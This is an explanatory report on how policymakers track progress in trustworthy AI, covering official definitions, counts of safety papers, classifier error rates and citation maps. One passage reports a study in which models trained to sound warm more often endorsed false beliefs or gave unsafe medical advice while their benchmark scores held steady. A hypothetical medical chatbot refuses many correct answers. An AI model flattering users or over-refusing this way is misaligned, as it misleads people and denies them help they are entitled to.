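# How policymakers track technical progress in trustworthy AI

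## What are policymakers trying to track, and why is it hard?

Governments call AI trustworthy when it is reliable, safe, secure, fair, explainable and accountable enough for its intended use. Researchers in universities, companies and public laboratories develop techniques to bring AI systems closer to that standard, and tests to show whether the techniques work. Policymakers follow this research because several of their decisions depend on it, but few of them have the training to judge the papers.

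Policymakers have to decide which research to fund and which safeguards to require. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a non-binding agreement from an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, says governments should consider long-term public investment in research on trustworthy AI. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity, according to *Recital 66* as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A legal requirement for robustness achieves little unless there are techniques for making systems robust and tests that can confirm they work.

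Public bodies also buy AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) that anyone commissioning or deploying a system first assess how trustworthy it is in the setting where it will be used. Governments increasingly test models themselves. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order encouraging developers of advanced AI to give the US government and certain infrastructure operators 30 days of access to a model before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Testers who have 30 days with a model need to know beforehand which tests are worth running.

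### What counts as trustworthy

Official definitions of trustworthy AI are lists of properties, and the lists differ. NIST names seven characteristics:

- **Valid and reliable:** there is objective evidence that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it keeps performing without failure over a stated period and under stated conditions.
- **Safe:** under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
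- **Secure and resilient:** it keeps out unauthorised users, and it either withstands unexpected events or degrades gracefully.
- **Accountable and transparent:** people can get suitable information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the outcomes.
- **Explainable and interpretable:** people can learn how the system reached an output and what that output means for the purpose at hand.
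- **Privacy-enhanced:** it safeguards people's autonomy, identity and dignity, for instance by limiting what others can observe about them.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed:** the people responsible for it address discrimination and harmful bias, including bias that nobody intended.

NIST treats the first of these as the base for the rest.

Like NIST's list, the EU's has seven items. *Recital 27* of the EU AI Act refers to seven principles that an independent expert group drew up for the European Commission in 2019. Five overlap with NIST's characteristics: technical robustness and safety, transparency, accountability, privacy (together with data governance), and fairness (together with diversity and non-discrimination). NIST does not list the other two as characteristics: human agency and oversight, and societal and environmental well-being. ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*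 summarises the expert group's broader test: trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust.

The OECD has only five principles, but they are broader than NIST's characteristics. One concerns inclusive growth and well-being, and another concerns the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Forty-seven jurisdictions had endorsed the principles by the time the OECD published *Evolving with innovation*, its account of the 2024 update.

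| Property | NIST | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performing as intended | Own item, and the base for the others | Within robustness, security and safety | Nearest item is technical robustness and safety |
| Human oversight | No item of its own | Within the human rights principle | Own item |
| Privacy | Own item | Within the human rights principle | Own item, with data governance |
| Explainability | Own item, with interpretability | Shares an item with transparency | Within transparency |
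| Environment | Only as something a safe system must not endanger | Within the growth and well-being principle | Shares an item with societal well-being |

These differences affect any count of trustworthy-AI research. A project to cut the energy that AI training consumes qualifies under the EU's list and arguably the OECD's, but does not clearly fit NIST's. Two analysts using different official definitions could therefore report different totals for the same country and year. The EU's own texts are also not fully consistent, since environmental well-being is among the principles in Recital 27 but not among the areas of binding requirement in Recital 66.

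The properties also do not always improve together. NIST warns of trade-offs; for example, privacy techniques can make a system less accurate when data are sparse. It leaves the choice of measures and acceptable scores to human judgment. Policymakers therefore have no single overall level of trustworthiness to track. It makes more sense to ask whether one property has improved in a particular use, and what got worse as a result.

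The OECD principles also depend on tracking because developers' duties on oversight, transparency and accountability apply in a manner "consistent with the state of the art". What a government can fairly ask of a company therefore changes as techniques improve, and a government that does not know the state of the art cannot tell whether the company has met its duty.

### From money to less harm

"Progress" in this field can mean at least five things. Inputs are the money and people that go into research. Outputs are what researchers publish, mainly papers. Results are what a technique achieves when tested. Uptake is whether developers build the technique into their products, and effect is whether harm falls. Strictly speaking, technical progress is an improvement in results. People often infer it from inputs or outputs, which are easier to count, and then assume that uptake and effect will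 follow.

The five can diverge widely, as this hypothetical example shows. A technique called Dosecheck makes a medical chatbot decline to answer when it is unsure of a drug dose. A health ministry spends €20 million on research into it, and the number of researchers on the topic doubles from 50 to 100. The number of papers barely changes, because most of the newcomers were already doing similar work and renamed their projects to qualify for the money.

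A year later, 150 papers have come out. Most are preprints, which authors post on a public server before other specialists have assessed them. Some later pass peer review, in which a journal or conference asks a few specialists to read a paper and advise on whether to publish it. Reviewers look at the method and the reasoning but seldom rerun the experiments, so a paper that passes has survived some criticism but may still be wrong. Even 150 papers may not lower the chatbot's error rate if nearly all of them try small variations on an approach that does not work.

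Then one team gets a good result on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks here are 1,000 questions about doses, and Dosecheck cuts the share of dangerous answers from 8% to 2%. This is real technical progress, but no developer adopts it because the chatbot now also refuses a quarter of the questions it used to answer correctly.

After another year, a less cautious version of Dosecheck comes out and the three largest developers switch it on, taking uptake from nothing to most of the market. Hospital admissions for wrong doses stay flat. Perhaps the patients who come to harm use other chatbots, or ask rambling questions unlike those in the benchmark. Or perhaps Dosecheck works well, but twice as many people now ask chatbots about medicines, and the extra use has cancelled the gain. Policymakers cannot tell from admission figures alone which explanation is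 right. Admissions could also fall for unrelated reasons, such as pharmacists starting to double-check prescriptions.

Policymakers have the least evidence on whether companies adopt safety practices and whether those practices work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, is the fullest official survey of the subject. It counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. These frameworks show some adoption on paper, but it is much less clear whether such practices reduce risk in the real world. The report attributes this mainly to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. Adoption is also hard for outsiders to check, because companies keep much of what they know about their training data and safety problems private.

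Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave afterwards. In one experiment they cite, language models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so an official watching only those scores would have missed the change.

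### The evidence dilemma

Evidence about what works comes last, often after the decision it should inform. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while evidence about new risks and how to reduce them emerges slowly, and major legislation usually takes years. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures that can become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

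The first edition says that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", in a passage that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes at length. The 2026 edition adds that they might cause harm. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes much the same problem on the page for its *Preliminary Report* (July 2026), and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities.

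The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find that robust evidence already exists for some, such as harm from AI-generated media. For risks from capabilities that do not exist yet, policymakers have only laboratory studies, modelling and theory, and waiting will not necessarily improve the evidence until the capability arrives.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments systematically neglect certain risks when they demand too much evidence. They cite the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when calls for better evidence delayed regulation and protected industry. The feared harm was real in both cases, so they illustrate the harm of waiting much better than the harm of a false alarm. But the paper's proposal does not depend on these examples. It would make finding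 and studying risks the first aim of regulation, and it sets out 15 goals to that end. *The California Report* also favours policy that speeds up the production of evidence.

If governments can get evidence sooner, they probably face a less stark choice between acting without it and waiting for it, though they still have to choose. China, the EU and the United States have all begun to introduce measures to do this, including safety evaluations and incident reporting. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to say how useful these measures will be.

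### Vocabulary, volume and staff

Progress is hard to track partly because governments define basic terms differently. In its joint roadmap of December 2022 (TTC (2022)), the EU–US Trade and Technology Council set out to support compatible definitions of terms such as "trustworthy", "risk" and "harm". NIST keeps tables, listed in its *Crosswalk Documents*, that match its vocabulary to that of the OECD, the EU, Singapore, Japan and international standards bodies. NIST's vocabulary is also changing. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), and NIST is still revising the framework, which is voluntary guidance and contains the seven characteristics.

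Even the term "artificial intelligence" has been in dispute since September 2026. On 29 September, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead. The technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order simply applies the new name to the existing legal definition of AI. California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term, and federal agencies use both. Giella found "AI" in half of the 12 Office of Science projects that the Department of Energy listed in an announcement about "Super Intelligence". NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page now describes work on "Trustworthy SI".

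This makes it harder to track research by keyword. The number of federal documents containing "artificial intelligence" could drop after September 2026 even if the underlying work hasn't changed. A search for "superintelligence" would return both speculation about machines smarter than any human and routine notices about ordinary software.

Policymakers also have a lot to read, and the amount keeps growing. The numbered references in Bengio and colleagues' survey pass 980 early in its third and last main chapter. Reading one each working day would take about four years, and those are only the works the survey cites. The survey covers evidence published before December 2025, so by the end of 2026 even this summary was a year behind.

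The third obstacle is a shortage of technical expertise. Bengio and colleagues report that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research at all, but they give no figures, so it is hard to say how large the shortage is or where it is worst. Officials who cannot assess a technique themselves will probably depend on people who can, and the people who know most about it often work for the company that built it. Hiring more experts would only partly solve this. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outside researchers can rarely repeat the work to check a developer's account of it.

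Governments use four main methods to track progress. Publication data (counts and maps of papers and their citations) show who is working on what. Technical tests measure what a technique achieves under set conditions. Expert panels review the evidence for officials and judge how reliable it is. Grant-making directs money towards chosen problems, and funders learn something about what the money achieved from grantees' progress reports. None of these methods measures harm directly. To do that, officials need records of what goes wrong once systems are in use, and these are still scarce.

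## How much safety research is there, and why do the counts disagree?

Policymakers who ask how much AI safety research exists usually get an answer in publications, because papers are the easiest part of the research to count. The best-known estimate is that safety makes up about 2% of all AI research. It comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that about 45,000 articles on AI safety were released between 2018 and 2023. An earlier edition gave the same share, which the news site Semafor took as a sign that there was more talk about safety than hard data.

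Two counts of safety research from 2026 look very different. The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset, covers the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 onwards. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that the safety share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

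| | ETO | AI Safety Research Tracker | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | AI articles with an English title or abstract, from a database of over 280 million articles | Main papers at three machine-learning conferences | Main papers at ten conferences: four on machine learning, three on language processing, three on ethics and society |
| Meaning of "safety" | Broad | Narrow | Narrow |
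| Who sorts the papers | A classifier trained on staff labels and hand-written rules | A language model | A language model, in two stages |
| Safety share | About 2% over 2018–2023 | 0.3% (2019) to 8.3% (2026) | 0.5% (2020) to 6.4% (2025) |

Surprisingly, the narrow definitions give the higher shares, partly because most of the growth came after ETO's window closed. In 2023, the last year in that window, both conference counts were 1.5%. The choice of papers probably explains the rest. ETO's database covers AI research from every field and journals of every standing, while the other two counts cover a few selective conferences. The conference counts are also a poor guide to the whole field because they leave out workshop papers, preprints and company reports, where a lot of safety research appears.

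| Year | Tracker: safety papers | Tracker: share | Silva and Oduro: safety papers | Silva and Oduro: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | not covered | not covered |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021, 2022 | 31, then 48 | 0.7%, then 1.0% | 126 over the two years | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 999 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | not covered | not covered |

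The two conference counts agree closely, but they are not independent. Both include ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, both use models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and both sort papers into four categories with nearly the same names. Their agreement shows that the method gives repeatable results, but if the models misclassify a certain kind of paper, they will probably do so in both counts.

### What each count means by safety

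ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what their makers intend in real-world conditions, with minimal harmful side effects. The definition includes robustness to unexpected or hostile inputs, explainability, unwanted bias and alignment with human values. It usually excludes privacy-preserving machine learning, research agendas and purely theoretical arguments about fairness. ETO deliberately made the definition broad, and it warns readers who define safety more narrowly that its figures may describe a different body of research.

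Silva and Oduro count as safety research only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. They are concerned with misuse, loss of human control, and help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They put papers on discrimination and privacy in an ethics category, and papers on the reliability of ordinary systems in a third. They class everything else as general machine learning.

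| Hypothetical paper | ETO | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a car's camera recognise road signs in fog | Safety | Reliability |
| Testing whether a hiring model marks down women | Safety | Ethics |
| Training a hospital model without exposing patient records | Usually not safety | Ethics |
| Stopping a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen | Safety | Safety |

The definition also changes the trend. ETO found that the yearly number of safety articles roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, but their share of AI research stayed at about 2% because the whole field was growing. Silva and Oduro's safety share rose thirteenfold, but adding their ethics papers reduces the growth to about two and a half times, from 5.1% of the total in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025. Much of the broader field was already well established in 2020, while research on highly capable systems was not. A minister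 could therefore truthfully report either steady or very rapid growth.

Even two counts with similar results may include different papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to filter out those that didn't belong. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords. That is 2.8% of the original set, close to Silva and Oduro's 3.1% across all six years.

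The resemblance is mostly a coincidence. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, and found that their own first screen had given only 27% of them that label. It had put another 31% in reliability and 32% in general machine learning, where some papers used safety vocabulary in an unrelated technical sense. The two teams agreed much more about ethics. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled as ethics, Silva and Oduro gave 81% the same label.

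### Searching for words

The easiest way to count is to search for keywords. Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) did this for CSET in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, using 13 terms, nearly all from NIST's description of trustworthy AI. They left out "valid" and "accurate" because almost any AI paper aims at valid results or accurate performance. Even so, 322,209 of the 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 (14%) had at least one of the terms in the title or abstract. That share is seven times ETO's.

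Probasco and colleagues then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each term. Only about half of the "safety" papers used the word roughly as NIST does. The others were about using AI to make something else safer, including one on software that detects whether people are wearing safety helmets. About a third of the "reliability" papers had the same problem, including one about a tunnel-boring machine. Nearly two-thirds of the "bias" papers used the word to mean a technical component of an algorithm rather than discrimination, although the study's summary describes the split as even. Searches for "privacy" and "fairness" found relevant papers much more consistently.

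Heavily cited papers from a single year may not be typical, so these proportions cannot be used to correct the total of 322,209. But they do show that the error varies a lot by keyword. A government that used keywords to compare research on "security" with research on "privacy" would overcount the first much more than the second.

Officials and researchers also favour different words. In *Trust Issues*, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) compared the same papers with ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the UK and the US. "Accountability" was among the most frequent terms in the policy documents but the rarest in the research, with 276 papers in 2021 compared with 14,812 for "reliability". Part of what governments mean by accountability is administrative and doesn't require computer science research, so the low count does not necessarily mean that researchers neglect something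 governments care about. Canada, for instance, makes a senior official responsible for each automated system that a federal programme uses.

The five governments do not always mean the same thing either. All of them want a human to answer for harm that an AI system causes, but CSET's *Summary of The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)* notes that they have not settled how to decide which human. They also differ on who should receive an explanation and what it should cover. Probasco and Curlee (2023), in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)*, warn that such differences could substantially affect trade and the development of international norms, but the later paper by Toney-Wails and colleagues finds no substantial disagreement on the common principles.

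### How ETO's classifier learned to recognise safety papers

ETO's *Documentation* for the Merged Academic Corpus, the database behind its count, describes how ETO trained a model to look at more than single words. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant to AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the articles using the same written definition, but the two sets of marks agreed only 75% of the time.

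A few thousand examples are not many to train a classifier on, and reading more takes time, so ETO's team wrote 83 labelling functions, small rules that each vote on whether an article belongs. An invented example is "vote yes if the abstract mentions adversarial examples". Of the real rules, 69 look for words, text patterns, places of publication or dates. The other 14 use groups of similarly worded articles and vote according to the group an article is in. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on articles that staff had already marked.

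Most articles get several votes, which sometimes conflict. Software combines the votes into a provisional label. These labels are less reliable than human ones but take almost no effort to produce, so ETO could also use 15,000 articles that nobody had marked. ETO then trained the classifier on the provisional labels. The classifier can learn words that tend to appear alongside those in the rules, and so find articles that no rule would catch. It can also learn the rules' mistakes. If none of the 83 rules covers a new line of research, the classifier may miss it too, and the count will then lag where the field is changing fastest.

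In ETO's tests, 73.1% of the articles the classifier picked were ones staff had marked as safety research (its precision), and it found 79.8% of all such articles (its recall). These scores are less reassuring than they sound when the thing being counted is rare.

### What errors do to a small share

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 AI papers, or 2%, are about safety. A classifier with 90% recall finds 180 of them. If its false-positive rate is 2%, it also wrongly labels 196 of the other 9,800 papers as safety research. It therefore counts 376 safety papers, fewer than half of them correctly, and the measured share is 3.8%, nearly twice the true share.

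As a formula:

measured share = (true share × recall) + ((1 − true share) × false-positive rate)

Turning this round gives the correction:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

With the unrounded figures from the example, that is (0.0376 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), which comes back to 0.02, or 2%.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the false-positive rate. If an analyst believed that the rate in this example was 1%, the formula would give a true share of 3.1%. At 3%, it would give 0.9%. Wrongly picked papers also flatten trends. If the true share doubled from 2% to 4%, the measured share would grow by less than half, from 3.8% to 5.5%, because the share of wrongly picked papers would barely change.

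ETO's published precision cannot be used directly in such a calculation, because ETO tested its classifier on articles that staff had deliberately gathered as likely to concern safety. Working backwards from the published scores, about 31% of the test articles were safety articles, and the classifier wrongly labeled about 13% of the rest as safety. If it did that across all AI research, it would report a share above 13%, not 2%, so it must make far fewer false positives on ordinary AI papers. ETO does not give that rate. With recall at 80%, a false-positive rate of 0.5% would mean a true share of 1.9%, and a rate of 1% would mean 1.3%. "About 2%" is therefore a reasonable estimate of the order of magnitude, but not much more precise than that.

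ETO's *Documentation* for its OpenAlex overlay describes a free file, updated monthly, that marks papers in a public research database as AI safety or not. An outside analyst could draw a few hundred of the marked papers at random, read the abstracts and count how many are actually about AI safety. Safety papers that the file missed would take longer to find, because they are scattered among millions of others.

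### Two stages and a second opinion

Silva and Oduro used a language model because it could take context into account. "Alignment", for example, can refer to human values or to lining up two images. In the first stage, the model read every title and abstract and chose one of the four categories. They instructed it to keep a paper as safety or ethics whenever it was unsure, since a later stage could remove a wrongly kept paper but not recover a lost one. It kept 8,374 papers, including 3,172 in the safety category.

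The second stage used a newer version of the model and a much longer prompt, with worked examples of borderline cases. The model rated the safety or ethics concern in each paper as a side note, one of several equal goals, or the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers where it was a side note, which left 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics. Running the long prompt only on papers that passed the first stage cost about 81% less than running it on all of them.

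To test the labels, they had a model from a different developer repeat both stages on samples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the first stage, the models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time, and kappa was 0.89, which is very good. In the second stage, they agreed on whether to confirm a paper 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46. Most papers pass the second stage, so two models that passed nearly every paper would often agree, even if they classified papers poorly. Chance alone would produce about 72% agreement, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) = 0.46. Gwet's AC1, a statistic less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.79.

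Both figures measure agreement between models, not agreement with people, so if both models misjudge a paper in the same way, kappa counts it as a success. One of the two authors checked only the papers on which the models disagreed, and sided with the study's model in 29 of 34 disputes over confirmation but only 12 of 30 over the first screen. In all 18 screening errors, the model kept a paper it should have dropped, as expected from its instructions.

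Silva and Oduro point out that the share before confirmation follows the same upward path, about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in each year. Safety research has clearly taken a larger share of these conferences, but how many times larger depends heavily on the confirmation stage, the least reliable step in the count. Adding 1.5 points to both ends turns the headline thirteenfold rise, from 0.5% to 6.4%, into a fourfold one, from 2.0% to 7.9%.

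### The missing American articles

Counts by country also require working out where the authors are based. ETO has published three editions of its figures, each covering six years, and they are inconsistent with each other. The first is in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, and the latest is its current country table.

| Years covered | Safety articles | With US authors | US share | Chinese share |
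|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | About 12,000 (implied) | 40% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 13,500 (implied) | 30% | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 (implied) | 11,829 | 21% | 12% |

Between the second and third editions, the total rose by about a quarter, while the number of articles with American authors fell by almost 1,700. The American count should have risen, because the newer window replaces 2018 with 2024, and American output was 66% higher in 2024 than in 2019, according to ETO. The fall is too large to be explained by rounding, so some articles from 2019 to 2023 must have lost their American label or dropped out of the safety count.

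ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the site with the country table, does not give a cause, but it does explain the counting rule. An article counts once for every country where at least one of its authors works. An article with no known affiliation is included in the world total but may be missing from the country figures. The Almanac's list of major changes ends in November 2023.

The change log for the underlying database points to a more promising explanation. In October 2025 ETO updated its data sources and its entity resolution model, the software that identifies "Google UK" and "Google Cloud Services" as Google and helps link organisations to countries. If the new software recognised fewer American organisations, the result would look much like this. Google ranked first among organisations in the 2018–2023 edition but is not in the top three of the latest one, while the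 Chinese Academy of Sciences has risen from outside the top ten to third. These changes fit a change in how ETO matches organisations, but ETO has not said that this is the reason, and the new data sources could have had a similar effect.

An earlier drop in the American share of the most cited tenth of safety articles got little attention. That share fell from 58% in the first edition to 44% in the second, while the European share rose from 15% to 17%. ETO described this as American authors losing "a couple percentage points" relative to Europeans, and said the difference might not be meaningful.

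The figures in the three editions do not support the conclusion that the United States lost half its share of AI safety research in two years, though a reader comparing them could easily draw it. Comparing countries within one edition is safer, except for China, because ETO covers few articles published only in Chinese.

### Whose harm counts as a safety problem

Silva and Oduro adopted a narrow definition of safety to criticise it. They argue that companies and governments that limit "safety" to catastrophic risks leave out harm that is already happening to Black people. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he stood for all humanity. On this view, those who define safety also decide whose suffering counts as a catastrophe rather than merely as "bias".

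The definition has practical consequences. Most of the leading developers' safety frameworks contain no trigger requiring a company to act on racial discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. Silva and Oduro expect the frameworks to influence which tests researchers build, and therefore which research can get funded.

Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down what would prove them wrong. One such result was research on race growing alongside safety research at the big technical conferences, which did not happen. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Across the safety and ethics categories, 254 papers treat race as a substantial or central topic, including two of those eight. Only three of the 254 describe racial harm in the language of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences,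 which publish 2.5% of all the papers.

Silva and Oduro's rules put most research on social bias in the ethics category, which partly explains why the safety category contains so little of it. They acknowledge this and rely on measures they consider independent of the categories. One of these, how often safety papers mention race, is not really independent, because the definitions determine which papers count as safety papers. The wording of abstracts and the place of publication are better evidence.

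The most persuasive cases are papers about tools that developers introduced to make AI safer. Several studies found that filters for toxic language and hate speech harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A filter that wrongly blocks ordinary speech is failing as a safety measure, but the researchers framed and published this work as ethics. An official who followed only safety papers would learn about the filters but not this side effect.

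There is also a good case for a narrow definition. Silva and Oduro chose theirs partly because it matches the risks companies have promised to act on, and partly because it keeps general improvements in reliability from being counted as safety research. A government worried about losing control of advanced AI learns little from a total that includes many papers on road signs and medical images, because that total could double even if nobody worked on loss of control. ETO's count probably makes the narrow field look larger than it is. Semafor pointed out that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, which strongly supports AI safety research, but a narrower count would have better served a funder hoping to show that the field is neglected.

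Roytburg and Miller describe an argument over priorities that underlies the one over definitions. Critics of safety research say it diverts money and talent from present harms to speculative ones, while critics of ethics research reply that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for engineers to build into a system. Neither complaint justifies leaving papers out of a count, because a funder needs to see both kinds of research to judge whether one is crowding out the other.

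Counts with separate categories are therefore the most useful for policymakers. They can add the papers in Silva and Oduro's ethics or reliability categories to the safety total if they want a broader measure, but splitting ETO's yes-or-no label into its parts would require classifying the papers again. Letting a paper belong to two categories would also help. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, 609 papers, nearly one in ten, matched both safety and ethics keywords, and a scheme that allows only one category would leave out one of those topics.

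## What can citation maps show about a field, and what do they miss?

Counting safety papers requires deciding first what safety research is, but with a citation map, analysts can make that decision later. They link papers that cite each other, use software to find the most densely linked groups, and then work out what each group is about. Officials can therefore find a line of research that nobody thought to search for. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* points out that keyword searches take a long time to build and can go stale.

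CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) offers a free online *Map of Science*. It sorts hundreds of millions of publications from every scientific field into more than 91,000 research clusters.

### From citations to clusters

ETO starts with a database of about 287 million articles and links two articles if one cites the other. Since December 2025, it has also linked articles whose titles and abstracts use similar wording. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that citations alone had sometimes grouped articles on unrelated subjects.

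An algorithm called Leiden then tries many ways of grouping the articles and keeps the one with the highest modularity:

modularity = share of links inside groups − share expected by chance

Suppose a small field has 100 citation links. Of these, 45 connect papers on robustness to each other, 45 connect papers on interpretability (the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model) to each other, and 10 run between the two topics. If the papers are grouped by topic, 90% of the links fall within a group. We would expect 50% to do so by chance. Modularity is the difference, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Assigning the papers to two groups at random would give a modularity close to zero.

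The algorithm is partly random, so two runs can put the same article in different clusters. To reduce this variation, ETO ran it five times and discarded any link between articles that landed in the same cluster fewer than three times. ETO then ran the algorithm again, dissolved clusters of fewer than 50 articles, and moved their articles to the remaining clusters most strongly linked to them.

At this point a cluster is identified only by a number. A language model writes its title and a one-sentence summary, using the cluster's keywords, research fields and the titles of its ten most central articles. ETO checks only some of these titles and summaries by hand, so it is worth reading a few abstracts before relying on a title.

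ETO also gives each cluster a growth rating. A rating of 90 means the cluster grew faster than 90% of the others over the past three years. ETO's analysts often combine this rating with size to find the "top" areas in a subject. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and biology* looked for clusters with at least 500 articles from the past five years and a rating of 75 or more. A young topic with 80 papers would not appear in such a search, however fast it was growing.

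ETO's map is also slow to show new topics. ETO last redrew its clusters in 2025 and has since added new articles to the existing clusters about once a month. Papers on a topic that emerged in 2026 therefore go into older clusters, which then appear to grow. The delay may be even longer because, according to ETO's documentation, it doesn't use articles less than 1,000 days old to form clusters. If so, only papers from before late 2022 shaped a map drawn in mid-2025.

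ETO warns that an expert might group some publications differently than its clusters do. Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, checked an earlier version of the map against review articles, which survey the research on a subject. On average, only 24% of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review, so a single cluster probably covers only part of a subject.

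### Where safety research turned up

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched CSET's map for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, a system works out what people want instead of following an objective its designers have fixed.

They could not avoid keywords entirely. They began with the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of their search terms and at least half the papers were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13 clusters. Then they read a random sample of titles and abstracts from those 13 and dropped the five clusters in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. The remaining eight held 15,197 papers.

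| Area | Clusters | Papers | Share judged relevant, by cluster | Leading regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% | US, with rapid growth in China |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% | US, with the EU close behind |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62–81% | US, then the EU and China |

The shares have a stated margin of 10 percentage points, but some are less certain. For one reward-learning cluster, the share is 81% in the main text and 56% in the appendix. Toner and Acharya found this area the hardest to judge because many of the papers were about robots copying human movements and had little to do with safety.

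The map showed that research on robustness was mostly about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail, such as a stop sign with stickers that a model reads as a speed limit sign. The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about them. A total count of papers would not have shown this concentration, which is more useful for a funder to know about than the size of the field. Toner and Acharya suggest that the topic's prestige may have led researchers to neglect related problems.

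One proposed explanation for Europe's strong showing in interpretability is the GDPR, the data protection law the EU adopted in 2016. Some lawyers read it as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The timing fits, but citations can't show why researchers chose a topic.

The search terms missed a cluster that was clearly about the risks of AI, which Toner and Acharya noticed while exploring the map. It held 1,268 papers and books, from technical work on safety to popular writing about the "singularity", and they judged 41% of them relevant. Its absence from the original 42 clusters shows how much the result still depended on the choice of keywords.

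CSET rebuilt the map before Toner and Acharya published, and none of their eight clusters stayed the same, so they had to list the nearest match for each. An official who wants to follow a field for several years therefore can't rely on a cluster's number to find it again.

Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco, also at CSET, searched more broadly for research on trustworthy AI. According to ETO's *Who cares about trust?*, they looked for clusters in which at least 25% of the articles were AI papers containing terms from NIST's risk framework. Eighteen clusters qualified, with 29,858 articles from the previous five years. Privacy, explainability and robustness were especially common topics, and most of the clusters were growing faster than three-quarters of all clusters on the map.

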